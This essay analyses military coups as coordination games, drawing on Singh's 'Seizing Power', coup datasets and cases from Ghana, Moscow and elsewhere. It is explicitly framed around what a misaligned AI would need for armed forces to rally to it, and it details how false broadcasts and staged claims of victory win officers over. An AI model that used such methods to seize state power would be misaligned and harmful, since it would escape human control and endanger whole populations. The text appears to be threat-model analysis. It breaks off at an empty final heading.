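# Coups as coordination games, and what an AI would need for armed forces to rally to it

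## What a coup is, and why joining one depends on what others do

A coup d'état is an illegal, open attempt by people inside the state, usually military officers, to remove the sitting executive. The officers who start one rarely command more than part of the armed forces, so much depends on what the rest do. Some political scientists, notably Naunihal Singh in *Seizing Power* (2014), argue that most of these other officers want to end up on the winning side, and that a coup succeeds when enough of them come to expect it to. If they are right, whoever can shape what officers expect of one another has much of the power needed to take over a state. Could an AI system, which has no rank or comrades, create that expectation?

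The question matters most for a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Such an AI may still be extremely capable.

### How scholars define a coup

The word "coup" once meant nearly the opposite of what it means now. Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues (2022), in *A Coup At the Capitol?*, trace it to the French scholar Gabriel Naudé, who in 1639 applied it to bold and lawless acts by princes in defence of the state. After the French Revolution, writers also used it for acts against rulers, and during the Cold War scholars used it mostly for military takeovers.

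In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne (2011) compared fourteen earlier datasets and found that they differed on who could carry out a coup and by what means. Powell and Thyne define a coup attempt as an "illegal and overt" effort by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting executive.

The target of a coup must be the chief executive. In 1959 military pressure forced the cabinet of Argentina's President Frondizi to resign, but Frondizi stayed in office, so Powell and Thyne do not count the episode. The attempt must also be illegal. A Thai general who bluntly advised the prime minister to step down in 2008 was applying political pressure within the law. Finally, there must be a visible move to take power, though nobody needs to die. Plots and rumours do not count, because governments sometimes invent plots to justify repression and real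 ones are hard to verify.

The perpetrators must belong to the state, though they need not be soldiers. Powell and Thyne include civilian officials because civilians often start a coup and the army decides later whether it will succeed. Counting only military attempts would therefore overstate how often coups succeed. Their example is Mamadou Dia, the prime minister of Senegal, whose 1962 attempt failed because he could not win support throughout the military.

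Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if its perpetrators seize power and hold it for at least seven days. The Soviet coup of 1991 failed by this measure because its leaders removed President Gorbachev for only three days. Powell and Thyne concede that a week is somewhat arbitrary. They considered asking instead whether the plotters had installed a government of their own choosing, but that requires knowing what the plotters wanted. The leaders of the 2005 coup in Mauritania, for instance, held elections and barred members of the military from standing.

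These criteria distinguish coups from mutinies, revolutions and civil wars. In a mutiny, soldiers or police defy their superiors without challenging the chief executive, as a group of Nepalese police did over inferior food rations. A revolution is carried out by large parts of the population. In a civil war, the rebels need have no ties to the government. When the FMLN guerrillas launched their first major offensive in El Salvador in 1981, they urged the army to defect, but no part of the government helped them, and Powell and Thyne classify the event as an insurgency. Powell and colleagues separate these kinds of events because those involving different actors and methods probably have different causes and consequences. They admit that, as a result, scholars now neglect events that narrowly miss the definition of a coup.

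A coup can have foreign help, as long as the foreigners play a supporting role. The overthrow of Iran's Prime Minister Mosaddeq in 1953 would probably not have happened without the CIA, but Iranians carried it out, so Powell and Thyne count it as a coup. They exclude the fall of Idi Amin in 1979 because the Tanzanian army overthrew him. By the same reasoning, officers who seized power because an AI system prompted them to would be staging a coup. The definition would probably not cover machines that took a capital with no officers on their side.

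It is harder to tell a mutiny from a coup while events are under way. On 29 August 2026 young soldiers in Niger took officers hostage at a base in the capital's main airport and fired on what the defence minister called "sensitive sites". The Associated Press report in AsiaOne's *Dozens of soldiers killed or arrested after an apparent mutiny* (2026) treated this as a mutiny. Powell and Thyne tentatively entered it as a coup attempt in the dataset they update online. Journal du Mali's *Niger : la mutinerie qui a visé le cœur du pouvoir* (2026) concluded three days later that the soldiers had gone far beyond a barracks protest, but that the public evidence did not yet show an organised plan to take power. Some forces were also heading for the capital, and an analyst told the Associated Press that it was unclear whether they were coming to help the mutineers or the junta.

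### How often coups succeed

Powell and Thyne checked 1,259 alleged coups and rejected about 810 of them. Of those, they could find no evidence that 171 had happened, another 167 involved no open attempt to take control, and 153 were rebel or insurgent fighting. Their list has 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227, or 49.7%, succeeded. Africa had 169 attempts, the Americas 145 and Europe 12. Attempts were most frequent in the mid-1960s and have become rarer since.

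Through the end of 2023, the same data contain 491 attempts, of which 245 succeeded, again about half. The data cover more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), so there was roughly one attempt for every 25. According to ADF Magazine, soldiers also deposed the governments of Guinea-Bissau and Madagascar in late 2025, while an attempt in Benin failed. Powell and Thyne have announced substantial revisions to their data, so these figures are provisional.

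The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, counts more realized coups. It lists 472, along with 408 attempted coups and 281 conspiracies, from 1945 to early 2026. Its list starts only five years earlier, so most of the difference must come from a broader definition of a coup. About 54% of its events succeeded, excluding conspiracies. Counting conspiracies as failures lowers the share to 41%.

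A failed coup can end in prison, exile or execution, so people who expect to lose mostly do not try. The success rate of about half therefore comes from attempts that somebody thought worth making, and we can infer little from it about the chances of a discontented officer with no following in the army.

### Two colonels

A coordination game is a situation in which each person's best choice is to do what most others do, so more than one outcome can sustain itself. In the smallest version of a coup, two colonels each command troops near the capital, and the coup succeeds only if both join. Each must choose without seeing the other's choice. If both join, each gains 1. A colonel who joins alone loses 3, which stands for prison or worse. A colonel who stays out gets 0 whatever the other does.

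| | Second colonel joins | Second colonel stays out |
|---|---|---|
| First colonel joins | 1, 1 | −3, 0 |
| First colonel stays out | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

The first number in each cell is the first colonel's payoff and the second number is the second colonel's.

If both colonels join, one who backed out would go from 1 to 0. If both stay out, one who joined alone would go from 0 to −3. Both outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither colonel can do better by changing only his own choice. The two outcomes where only one joins are not stable, because the colonel who joined would rather be out and the other would rather be in.

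Which of the two stable outcomes occurs depends on what each colonel believes about the other. Let *p* be the probability, in the first colonel's mind, that the second will join. His expected payoff from joining is then

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−3) = 4*p* − 3.

Staying out gives 0, so joining is better only if 4*p* − 3 is greater than 0, which means *p* must be above 75%. If he thinks the other colonel is 60% likely to join, he expects to lose 0.6 by joining, and at 90% he expects to gain 0.6. With a gain of *G* and a loss of *L* in place of 1 and 3, the threshold is *L* / (*G* + *L*). Increasing the penalty for a lone rebel from 3 to 9 would raise the threshold to 90%, and cutting the penalty to 1 would lower it to 50%.

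Both colonels may stay in barracks even though each would prefer a successful coup to no coup, and an outsider could easily mistake their caution for loyalty. An outsider could also wrongly assume that a colonel who joins strongly opposes the ruler, when he may only have concluded that his colleague is about to move.

In some other games, wanting the same outcome is enough for players to coordinate. *Unwritten rules* (Misyak, Melkonyan and Chater, 2014) describes one called Hi–Lo, in which two players each pick "Hi" or "Lo" and receive money only if they match, with more for matching on Hi. In experiments, people pick Hi, which carries no extra risk because a mismatch pays zero whichever option they chose. For the colonels, staying out is safe whatever the other man does, but joining is ruinous if he hesitates. A colonel who has no idea what his colleague will do, and puts the chance that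 he joins at one half, should therefore stay out.

The game leaves out a good deal, including the risk of ending up on the losing side by staying out. That can't happen with only two colonels, but it can in a real army, and models with many officers can allow for it. The game also assumes that each colonel would join if he were sure the other would. An officer who would refuse on principle has no coordination problem, and if most officers are like him, expectations matter much less than Singh supposes.

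### Common knowledge

It is not enough for each colonel to know that the other wants the ruler gone. Suppose a friend tells the first colonel that the second would gladly join if he had company. The second colonel has heard nothing about the first, so he will probably stay out, and the first, seeing this, must stay out as well. The first colonel could send a note saying that he is willing too, but he could not tell whether it had arrived, and the second colonel would know this.

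The colonels lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Next Big Idea Club's *From Game Theory to Gossip* illustrates this with the story of the emperor's new clothes. Every onlooker could already see that the emperor was naked, but once a boy blurted it out in front of everyone, each of them knew that the rest knew, and their deference turned to ridicule.

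The economist Michael Suk-Young Chwe built a theory of public ceremony on this distinction in *Rational Ritual* (2001). *From Weddings to Football, the Value of Communal Activities*, an article on his argument, uses a presidential inauguration as its example. It matters less what the president says than that everyone watching knows that everyone else is watching, because people more readily accept an authority when they know that others accept it. Singh's account of coups draws heavily on Chwe, according to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. A broadcast can create this shared knowledge in an army, as the boy did in the crowd, if officers hear it and know that their colleagues have heard it.

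Officers who hear the same broadcast may not all believe it. On 7 December 2025, soldiers in Benin announced that they had ousted President Patrice Talon, while his entourage said that he was safe and that the army was regaining control, AFP's *Africa coups* (2025) reported that day. Any officer following the news then had to choose between two conflicting public claims. The attempt failed, but its failure is weak evidence about officers' expectations, because regional forces and the Nigerian Air Force intervened against it.

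### Focal points

Even common knowledge of the payoffs doesn't determine what the two colonels will do. They could agree on every number in the payoff table and still both stay out, because the facts they share are equally consistent with both joining and both staying out. Something else has to lead them to expect the same outcome.

A focal point, also called a Schelling point, is the option that people converge on without agreeing beforehand, because each expects the others to pick it. The economist Thomas Schelling named it in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his best-known example, two people must meet in New York City tomorrow but cannot tell each other where or when. According to the American Economic Association, many of his students chose to wait under the clock at Grand Central Station at noon. Schelling told the Richmond Fed (2005) that he had designed the exercise to find out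 whether people could coordinate without communicating. The survey was informal, and students who share a culture may agree more easily than strangers would. The station did not have to be the best place to meet, only the one that each student thought of first and expected the other person to think of first.

For officers, obedience is usually the focal point. Everyone in the army obeyed the government yesterday, and everyone knows it, so an officer with no other information will expect his colleagues to obey today. Obedience is also the safe choice in the two-colonel game, which further helps the ruler. Plotters have to replace it with an equally conspicuous focal point. A senior general's name is one candidate, since officers are used to expecting others to follow him. An Australian Outlook review of Singh's book notes a high correlation between the rank of those who start a coup and its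 success. That fits the idea of a focal point, but senior officers also tend to command more troops, so the correlation alone cannot show whether expectations or firepower made the coups succeed.

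## The view that coups succeed by making victory look certain

In *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh treats a coup as a coordination game among officers, usually won by the side that makes its victory look certain. He contrasts this with two older views, that the stronger force wins and that the more popular cause wins. He thinks a general's rank helps a coup mainly by making the general's claim of victory believable.

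Singh calls the technique "making a fact", a phrase that goes back at least to 2005, when he finished a Harvard doctoral dissertation titled *Making Facts*. Plotters make a fact when they present their victory as settled and officers act as if it were, which makes the victory real once enough officers do so.

### What officers want when a coup begins

An officer who learns that a coup is under way may have only hours to choose a side. Singh holds that the officer mainly wants to avoid ending up among the losers and to keep units of the same army from killing one another. In a *Foreign Policy* interview excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups* (2019), Singh called avoiding civil war the officer's primary consideration.

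Naunihal Singh's example of what officers dread is the Spanish Civil War, which grew out of a coup that neither succeeded nor failed quickly. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), he says that officers sometimes report backing the side that seemed to be winning, even though they wanted the other side to win, because they would not drag the country into bloodshed for their own politics. Officers also told him they would not sacrifice their subordinates to a lost cause. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Singh uses this to explain why coups usually cause few deaths.

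On this view, heavy fighting is a sign of weak plotters. Singh made this point in On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, shortly after Turkey's failed coup of July 2016. Turkey's earlier coups had killed almost nobody (he recalled three deaths in 1960), but in 2016 aircraft attacked targets in Ankara.

Singh models these wishes with a standard game called the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to meet but prefer different places. Suppose one officer, the loyalist, prefers the government and another, the sympathiser, prefers the coup.

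| | Sympathiser backs the coup | Sympathiser backs the government |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalist backs the coup | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Loyalist backs the government | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The loyalist's payoff comes first in each cell. Unlike the two colonels in the earlier game, neither man has a safe option, because a split is bad for both whichever side he is on. Let *p* be the probability the loyalist assigns to the sympathiser backing the coup. Backing the coup gives the loyalist *p* on average, and backing the government gives him 2(1 − *p*), so he backs the coup when *p* is above two-thirds. By the same arithmetic, the sympathiser backs the coup when he thinks the loyalist is more than one-third likely to back it. If each man thinks the other is 60% likely to back the coup, the loyalist backs the government, the sympathiser backs the coup, and the army splits.

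Now suppose that a split means civil war, in which each man loses 10. The loyalist's threshold falls from 67% to about 52%, and the sympathiser's rises from 33% to about 48%, so at 60% both men now back the coup. If each man loses *C* in a split, the thresholds are (2 + *C*)/(3 + 2*C*) for the loyalist and (1 + *C*)/(3 + 2*C*) for the sympathiser. Both approach one half as *C* grows, so officers' politics affect their choices less the more they dread fighting each other.

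Singh's theory therefore depends on officers strongly dreading bloodshed within the army. In *Seizing Power*, a review of the book, Sutton (2016) notes that the theory assumes officers on both sides will accept an outcome they dislike to avoid that bloodshed. The coordination game does not describe officers who would rather fight a civil war than live under the other side.

### How a claim of victory becomes true

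Plotters first have to make it unclear who is in charge, because obedience remains the focal point as long as everyone assumes that the government is in control. A soldier in barracks may hear gunfire and rumours without knowing how many units have joined the coup. This uncertainty helps explain why plotters seize places of little military use. Singh told On the Media that a parliament building has no tactical relevance, but whoever holds it can take down one side's flag and put up another.

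The plotters then fill the gap with a public claim of victory. "What you say is 'We've already won,'" Singh told the *New York Times* in 2019, in a passage quoted by the Kellogg Institute. By his account, plotters who ask for help admit that they do not yet have it. He told GZERO Media, in *Why Juan Guaidó's "Coup" Failed*, that the broadcast is aimed at other officers rather than the people of the country, and that a long list of grievances wastes airtime. According to Orbach's (2017) summary of Singh's view in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, plotters should also say that most of the people who matter have pledged their support.

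Whether officers believe the claim depends partly on who makes it. Singh reasons that a general who shows his face on television takes a great personal risk, so viewers infer that he expects to succeed. In 2016 the Turkish plotters had a newscaster read an unsigned statement, which in Singh's view lacked credibility because nobody could tell who was behind it. Juan Guaidó, the Venezuelan opposition leader who called on the army to abandon President Maduro in 2019, did show his face, with soldiers standing behind him, but they were low-ranking and Singh thought they carried little weight.

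Everyone also has to hear the claim at about the same time. A unit commander who reads a message on social media does not know how many other commanders have seen it. Venezuelan commanders had reason to think that few had, since following Guaidó's account could have drawn the attention of military intelligence. Coups are decided in hours, and even a message that spreads widely on social media spreads more slowly than a broadcast.

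The plotters want active help, but their claim of victory can work even if most officers who hear it just stay out of the way. Standing aside is much less dangerous than resisting. A commander who resists must order his men to fire on fellow soldiers, perhaps for a government that has already fallen, and he may find that no other unit is doing the same.

From outside, a battalion that stays in barracks because its commander is undecided looks the same as one whose commander has joined the plotters. Other commanders see that nobody is resisting, so the claim that the army supports the coup becomes more credible to them. Some then declare for the plotters and help suppress the remaining opposition. At that point, Singh says, the plotters have the control they claimed to have.

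### Why a claim can work without being believed

A false claim can have this effect even if it deceives nobody. Each of the two colonels will join only if he thinks the other is more than 75% likely to join. A broadcast announces that the whole army supports the coup. The first colonel knows this is false, because nobody has asked him. He thinks there is a 60% chance that the second colonel believes the broadcast and will join because of it, which is not enough to make the first colonel join.

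But the second colonel might also join without believing it. He too may suspect that others will be taken in and decide not to be left behind. Suppose that the first colonel puts the chance of this at one half if his colleague is a disbeliever. The total probability that the second colonel joins is then

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8,

which is above 75%, so the first colonel joins. If the second colonel reasons in the same way, he joins too. Both colonels recognised the claim as a lie, and each joined because of what he thought it would do to the other.

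Even if the first colonel were certain that his colleague had seen through the broadcast, he might think that his colleague expected him to believe it and would join for that reason. The broadcast fails when both men know, and know that the other knows, that it will persuade nobody to join. Plotters therefore have less to fear from an officer who privately doubts them than from one who contradicts them on the air.

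Governments can use the same method. When soldiers attempted a coup in Spain in 1981, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in military uniform to oppose it. Singh credits that broadcast with defeating the coup. By the same logic, a ruler whom most officers dislike can stay in power for years if no public signal disrupts their habit of obeying.

Officers also judge a coup's chances by past coups. If the last coup in their country succeeded, an officer may expect this one to succeed, and expect his colleagues to think so too. He also has less reason to fear that joining will start a long war. Singh thinks this is part of why coups recur in the same countries.

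### How Singh tested the idea

Singh uses worldwide statistics, along with interviews and case studies that come almost entirely from Ghana. Ghana is an unusually good place to study the question because people of different ranks in the same army attempted coups repeatedly, with different results.

In a 2014 article for Good Authority, Singh says he spent 300 hours talking with participants in ten Ghanaian coup attempts, including people who had fought on either side. He interviewed people for around six hours each, which would mean about fifty people if every interview was that long, and then talked to others who knew them. They were willing to talk partly because they thought the era of coups was over and he was asking about history.

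Most of the officers told Singh that their own politics had little to do with which side they took. This directly supports the theory, but they were describing their motives years later, and Singh learned to distrust such testimony. Some plotters told him convincingly that they had acted because an elected leader had become less democratic, but he later found that they had been plotting for years before that. An officer has a similar reason to say that he changed sides to spare his men when he was really protecting himself. Singh's prediction would still hold in that case, because either motive would lead the officer to join the likely winner. It would not hold if the officers had secretly acted on their politics.

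The statistical part of *Seizing Power* uses 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000. *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (Anderson, 2016) quotes Singh's definition of an attempt as an explicit action to overthrow the government that involves some part of the military, police or security forces. To count as successful, an attempt must displace the government for at least a week, as Powell and Thyne also require, and the new government must be substantively different. Singh defines the perpetrators more narrowly than Powell and Thyne do, because soldiers or police must take part. Yet he counts more attempts in fifty years than they do in sixty, so his list must contain events that theirs leaves out.

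Half of all Asian countries had at least one coup attempt in this period, as did 67% of Latin American countries and 80% of those in sub-Saharan Africa. Singh used the data to study what distinguishes successful attempts from failed ones. He used fixed effects, which compare each country with itself over time, and techniques for rare events, since most countries have no coup in most years.

Singh also found that coups are more likely to succeed where earlier ones did. Like the link between rank and success, this fits the coordination account. A government's popularity seems to make no difference. Singh had no polls for most countries and years, so he used economic growth and regime type as stand-ins for public support. Coups were no less likely to succeed against governments with high growth, or against democracies and one-party regimes, than against others.

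None of these variables measures what officers expected of each other. The link with rank may partly reflect firepower, and a country where coups keep succeeding may simply have weak governments. We have to look at what happened inside particular coups for evidence about expectations. Singh examines seven Ghanaian attempts between 1967 and 1981 and the 1991 Soviet attempt.

### Coups from the top: Ghana, 1978

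Singh groups coups by the plotters' rank, because rank determines how they can reach other officers. Generals can call a meeting. Middle-ranking officers command troops but cannot summon their superiors, so they depend on seizing a broadcaster. Ordinary soldiers can do neither easily and begin with a mutiny, which breaks the chain of command.

A meeting is a powerful way to create common knowledge. The people whose choices matter are in one room, where each can see how the others react. A few of them speak confidently in favour of removing the ruler, and someone asks whether anyone objects. Nobody wants to object first without knowing who would support him. The silence looks like agreement, and everyone has seen it. This can work even if most of those present oppose the coup, because an opponent who kept quiet will find it hard to rally the others afterwards.

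By 1978, nearly all of Ghana's senior commanders wanted to remove General Ignatius Acheampong, the military head of state, who had purged middle-ranking officers in 1975 and concentrated power in his own hands. But they could not find out that they agreed, because if they had all met without him, it would have looked like a conspiracy. A commander who raised the matter privately with one colleague would have taken a serious risk and learned only that man's views.

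Acheampong accidentally gave the plotters a reason to meet when he sent one of his generals a letter criticising the military command structure. The general used it as a pretext to call a series of meetings, since senior officers could properly discuss a president's complaint about how the forces were run. The meetings ended in Acheampong's office, where the commanders removed him without bloodshed and General Fred Akuffo took his place.

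The letter gave the commanders no new troops, and by Singh's account they already opposed Acheampong when it arrived, but now they could meet. At the meetings, each commander could learn the others' views in front of everyone else. The general who called them needed both his rank and an innocent reason to do so. Force may still have mattered, because these men commanded the army and a president facing all of them at once had little hope of resisting, but they had commanded it for some time without acting.

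### Coups from the middle

A colonel has no such channel, because if he invites the generals to a meeting, they may well have him arrested. But he can use his troops to take the main radio or television station and broadcast to every barracks at once, including those his superiors command. The broadcast serves the same purpose as the generals' meeting, but the officers listening cannot see how their colleagues are reacting, so he has to describe that reaction.

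A coup can therefore fail because its broadcast is unclear. Hugo Chávez, then a Venezuelan lieutenant colonel, had widespread support when he tried to overthrow President Pérez in 1992. According to The Strategy Bridge, Singh attributes the coup's failure to the plotters' garbled message. Officers who might have joined could not tell from it that others were joining.

A coup led by middle-ranking officers can also succeed only briefly. Lieutenant Colonel Damiba, whom Singh describes as a middle-level officer, overthrew the president of Burkina Faso in January 2022, and other officers overthrew him eight months later. Both groups said they acted because the government had failed to protect the country from jihadists. By Singh's reasoning, the first coup would also have encouraged the second, since officers had just seen one work.

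### Coups from the bottom: Jerry Rawlings

Singh finds that coups from the lower ranks are more likely than others to turn violent. The soldiers have to defy their own officers before they can confront the government. According to the Good Authority review of Singh's book, Major Abubakar Sulemana sprained his ankle jumping out of a window to avoid being shot during one of the attempts led by Jerry Rawlings, a Ghanaian air force officer.

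Rawlings took power twice. On 4 June 1979, Flight Lieutenant Rawlings became the leader of a group of young officers who overthrew Akuffo's regime. After a few months, they handed power to an elected president, Hilla Limann. Rawlings overthrew Limann on 31 December 1981 with fewer than a dozen armed soldiers.

A dozen men could not have defeated the Ghanaian army by force, but most of the army never fought them. The government had broadcast warnings about the threat that Rawlings posed and pleaded with people not to cooperate with him. Singh argues that this made the government look weak, because a secure government would simply have arrested a dozen men. Soldiers who heard the warnings could infer that Rawlings was dangerous and that the government was unsure of its own army, and they knew that other soldiers had heard the same warnings.

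A soldier confronted by Rawlings's men did not know how many others had joined them. If he resisted, he might find himself alone against the new government, so it was easiest to let them pass. Each soldier who stood aside made the coup look larger to the next one. The soldiers did not have to like Rawlings or believe any particular claim about his strength for this to happen.

Rawlings had advantages that an unknown corporal with the same dozen men would have lacked. Soldiers knew his name and had seen him take power only two and a half years earlier. If officers judge a new attempt by the outcome of the last one, as Singh believes, that record must have made his success easier to imagine. He also needed to move quickly, because he would look strong only until others learned how few men he had. Plotters normally have to announce their own strength to the public, but his opponents did it for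 him.

### A coup with nearly everything: Moscow, August 1991

The Soviet coup of August 1991, by contrast, began from a strong position. The plotters included almost all the senior members of the government, and according to The Strategy Bridge, all the high-level officers supported them. They moved while President Gorbachev was away from Moscow on holiday. The coup still collapsed in three days, which suggests that office and firepower are not enough to decide a coup.

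The plotters failed to detain Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, which was then part of the Soviet Union. He reached the Russian parliament building and gave several speeches there denouncing the coup as illegitimate. His allies spread word that it was falling apart. According to Orbach's summary of Singh's account, they said that the plotters were decrepit, elderly generals without support, and that officers and soldiers were deserting them in great numbers. Much of this was untrue. The plotters had far more force than Yeltsin and had surrounded him.

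The plotters could have ordered an assault on the parliament, but it would have worked only if the troops obeyed, and the plotters had begun to doubt that they would. They argued, distrusted one another and delayed the attack. At the last moment, almost certain that the soldiers would refuse, they called it off. Orbach reports that the coup crumbled shortly afterwards.

Yeltsin's campaign thus influenced the plotters' expectations as well as the army's. Each plotter had to judge whether the soldiers would obey and whether his fellow plotters would hold firm. Talk of desertion made both seem less likely, and once the plotters hesitated, the rumours of their weakness became true.

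The plotters' senior rank let them reach the whole army, but they did not use it to establish quickly that the outcome was settled. Every hour that Yeltsin kept speaking weakened their claim to be in control. He had a small force, a visible place to speak from, and an office that made it plausible that soldiers would side with him. His speeches gave wavering officers a reason to think that others were wavering too.

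The case is good evidence that rank and firepower are not enough, but weaker evidence that they are unimportant, because the plotters could have used force to prevent the contest. If they had arrested Yeltsin in the first hours, he would not have spoken from the parliament, and the army might have heard only one claim about who was winning.

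## The rival views: force and popular support

Yeltsin's escape in Moscow also fits an older view, which treats a coup as a short battle. On this view, the plotters lost because they failed to seize the man who could organise resistance. Another view treats a coup as a kind of election, which the more popular side wins. An AI that tried to take over a state would need control of armed units if the first view is right, a popular cause if the second is, and a believable claim of victory if Singh's is.

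### Coups as short battles

Edward Luttwak's handbook *Coup d'État* (2016, first published in 1968) is the best-known statement of the battle view. Luttwak defines a coup as plotters infiltrating "a small but critical segment of the state apparatus" and using it to end the government's control of the rest (quoted in Quinlivan 1999).

Luttwak argues that in a modern state, orders flow down from a small number of offices, and most officials and soldiers obey whoever occupies them. Plotters therefore need to seize the points from which the state is run and hold them until the rest of the state begins to obey, but they don't have to defeat the whole army. The main danger comes from units outside the plot that are close enough to interfere.

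Suppose an army has 10,000 soldiers and 1,500 of them follow the plotters. If 1,000 loyal soldiers can reach the capital tonight and the other 7,500 need two days, the plotters have a three-to-two advantage tonight, even though the loyalists outnumber them more than five to one overall. Secrecy and speed matter because they preserve this temporary advantage, and a ruler who escapes can end it by calling in more troops.

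According to a 1969 Kirkus review of his book, Luttwak's preconditions for a coup are a poor economy, a centralised government, political participation confined to a few people, and substantial freedom from foreign control. A centralised state has fewer points to seize, a politically inactive public is less likely to resist, and a foreign protector could send troops that the plotters cannot match.

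Luttwak thinks a coup's success depends on more than firepower. In *Why the coup was doomed from the start*, a commentary on Turkey's failed coup of 2016, he says that planners need few soldiers if they detain uncooperative commanders and their early success draws in others. Singh also expects officers to join the side that seems to be winning. But Luttwak thinks real gains persuade them, whereas Singh thinks a well-made claim of success can persuade them before there are any gains.

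Singh's main objection to the battle view, as Orbach summarises it, is that fear of civil war makes both sides limit their use of force, so the losers usually surrender or flee. A Brookings commentary on Turkey argues the opposite, that plotters have every reason to fight to the end because failure usually means a long prison sentence or worse. Both may be right, since soldiers in a failing coup can often back out when their leaders cannot.

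### Coups as elections

On the second view, each side in a coup tries to convince officers and civilians that it deserves to govern. The British political scientist Samuel Finer made an early case that legitimacy matters in *The Man on Horseback* (1962). He argued that armies have weapons, discipline and a chain of command but lack the moral right to rule. Where people are strongly attached to their civilian institutions, soldiers who seize power will struggle to get anyone to obey them.

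Support can come from within the army or from the public. Orbach recalls a historian who called the July 1944 plot against Hitler the last vote in Nazi Germany, in which only the generals took part and nearly all chose Hitler. Civilians can affect a coup by filling the streets or refusing to work for the new rulers, and soldiers may be unwilling to fire on them.

In the game between the loyalist and the sympathiser, this view would be right if both men cared much more about politics. Each gained 2 if both backed the side he preferred and 1 if both backed the other side. If the 2 were 10 instead, the loyalist would back the coup only if he thought the sympathiser was more than 91% likely to back it (10/11), while the sympathiser would back it as long as he thought the loyalist was more than 9% likely to (1/11). If each man's estimate fell between those figures, both would follow their politics,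 and a broadcast could change either man's mind only by making the outcome look almost certain.

Fear of civil war would still push both thresholds towards one half, but it would have to be much greater. When politics mattered less, a loss of 10 for each man in a split brought the thresholds to about 52% and 48%. Now the loss would have to be 98 to have the same effect. Singh and the defenders of the election view therefore disagree partly about how much officers care about who governs compared with how much they fear fighting one another.

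Singh's own finding that coups recur in the same countries also fits the election view. He explains the recurrence partly by what officers learn to expect from each other. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* suggests that soldiers and parts of the public may also come to see coups as an acceptable way of doing politics. But popular acceptance could explain why officers attempt coups without explaining which attempts succeed.

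A Council on Foreign Relations article compares Egypt in 2013 with Turkey in 2016. Egyptian crowds celebrated when the army removed President Morsi, and his removal lasted. Turkish crowds were outraged by the attempt to remove President Erdoğan, and it failed. The comparison suggests that popular support matters, but the cases differ in other ways. The Egyptian army acted as an institution, while only part of the Turkish army took part. The Egyptian army also cut off at least three pro-Morsi satellite channels, according to a news clip in On the Media's programme, whereas Erdoğan kept access to television.

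Opinion polls have not reliably predicted support for coups. The reviewer of Singh's book for Good Authority once judged another coup in Lesotho unlikely because an overwhelming majority of its citizens rejected military rule. After Singh replied with the example of Mali, she conceded that such polls do not predict whether people will support a later coup. This weakens forecasts based on polls more than it does Finer's argument, since people may dislike military rule in general and still welcome the removal of a particular president.

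### Criticisms of Singh's evidence

Beth Rabinowitz, a political scientist who reviewed *Seizing Power* for The Strategy Bridge, thinks Singh underrates loyalty and legitimacy. Her best example, one of his own cases, is the 1967 attempt to overthrow the National Liberation Council, the junta that then ruled Ghana. By Singh's account, the plotters came close because they controlled the message and created enough confusion to discourage senior officers from opposing them. But middle-ranking officers loyal to the junta then confronted and arrested the plotters.

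Rabinowitz concludes that loyalty outweighed messaging, and she finds it odd that Singh uses the case to support his theory. The case partly supports him, because the confusion restrained the officers with the most power to resist. The actions of the men who made the arrests are harder to explain with his theory. They may have been loyal enough to take the risk whatever others did, or they may have realized that the plotters were few and backed the likely winner. To choose between these explanations, we would need to know what they believed just before they acted. An officer who thought the coup was winning and still tried to stop it would be evidence against Singh.

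Rabinowitz also argues that legitimacy may come before messaging. Plotters may be able to spread a convincing message, or even get into a radio station, only because soldiers already see the regime as illegitimate. If the regime is popular, perhaps no message would work. She suggests this is why several coups against Rawlings's junta failed in its early years. Singh does not examine these coups.

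Orbach's two historical cases support this argument. On 20 July 1944, the conspirators' claim that the whole army had joined them at first swayed many German officers. Once Propaganda Minister Goebbels announced on the radio that Hitler was alive, even some of the conspirators' supporters deserted them. Both sides had assumed from the start that the troops would not follow the conspirators while Hitler lived. The troops' attachment to Hitler therefore determined which claims officers could believe, even in what looks like a contest over expectations.

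In February 1936, junior officers led more than a thousand Japanese soldiers into central Tokyo, and some undecided officers considered joining them. The emperor ordered his generals to put the revolt down, and the rebels lost their support within days. Singh could call the order a public signal, since each officer expected the others to obey it. But they expected this because they shared a belief in the emperor's divine authority. In such cases, legitimacy produces the expectations, though the expectations may still decide the outcome.

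Singh also holds that a history of failed coups makes officers doubt that the next one will succeed. Rabinowitz replies that officers could just as easily blame those failures on the plotters' incompetence, especially if the next coup has a respected new leader.

Rabinowitz's objection to Singh's first case study, Acheampong's purge of 1975, is narrower. Political scientists call such a move by a sitting ruler a self-coup, or *autogolpe*. Rabinowitz points out that most scholars would not count Acheampong's purge as a coup, because nearly all autocrats do something similar. It would also fail Powell and Thyne's definition, since nobody tried to remove the executive. She adds that an episode with neither a battle nor anything like an election cannot show that coordination explains coups better than force or popular support does. Singh's other cases do not depend on this one, so the objection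 does limited damage to his argument.

Orbach questions the sample as a whole because it leaves out the coups of interwar Europe, China and Japan. Nearly all the case studies come from Ghana, so the findings may partly reflect the behavior of African armies after independence.

Finally, Rabinowitz notes that several coups have failed even though the plotters controlled the national broadcaster. She acknowledges the answer in Singh's book that the quality of the message also matters. His example is Chávez's garbled message in Venezuela in 1992. If Chávez had as much support as Singh says, Chávez's defeat also counts against the election view.

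This answer could make the theory impossible to disprove, because almost any broadcast can look garbled after a coup has failed. Singh needs a standard for judging broadcasts before the outcome is known. His own advice comes close to one. He says a known senior officer should appear in person, say that the coup has already succeeded and claim the army's backing, while rival channels stay silent.

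### Turkey, July 2016

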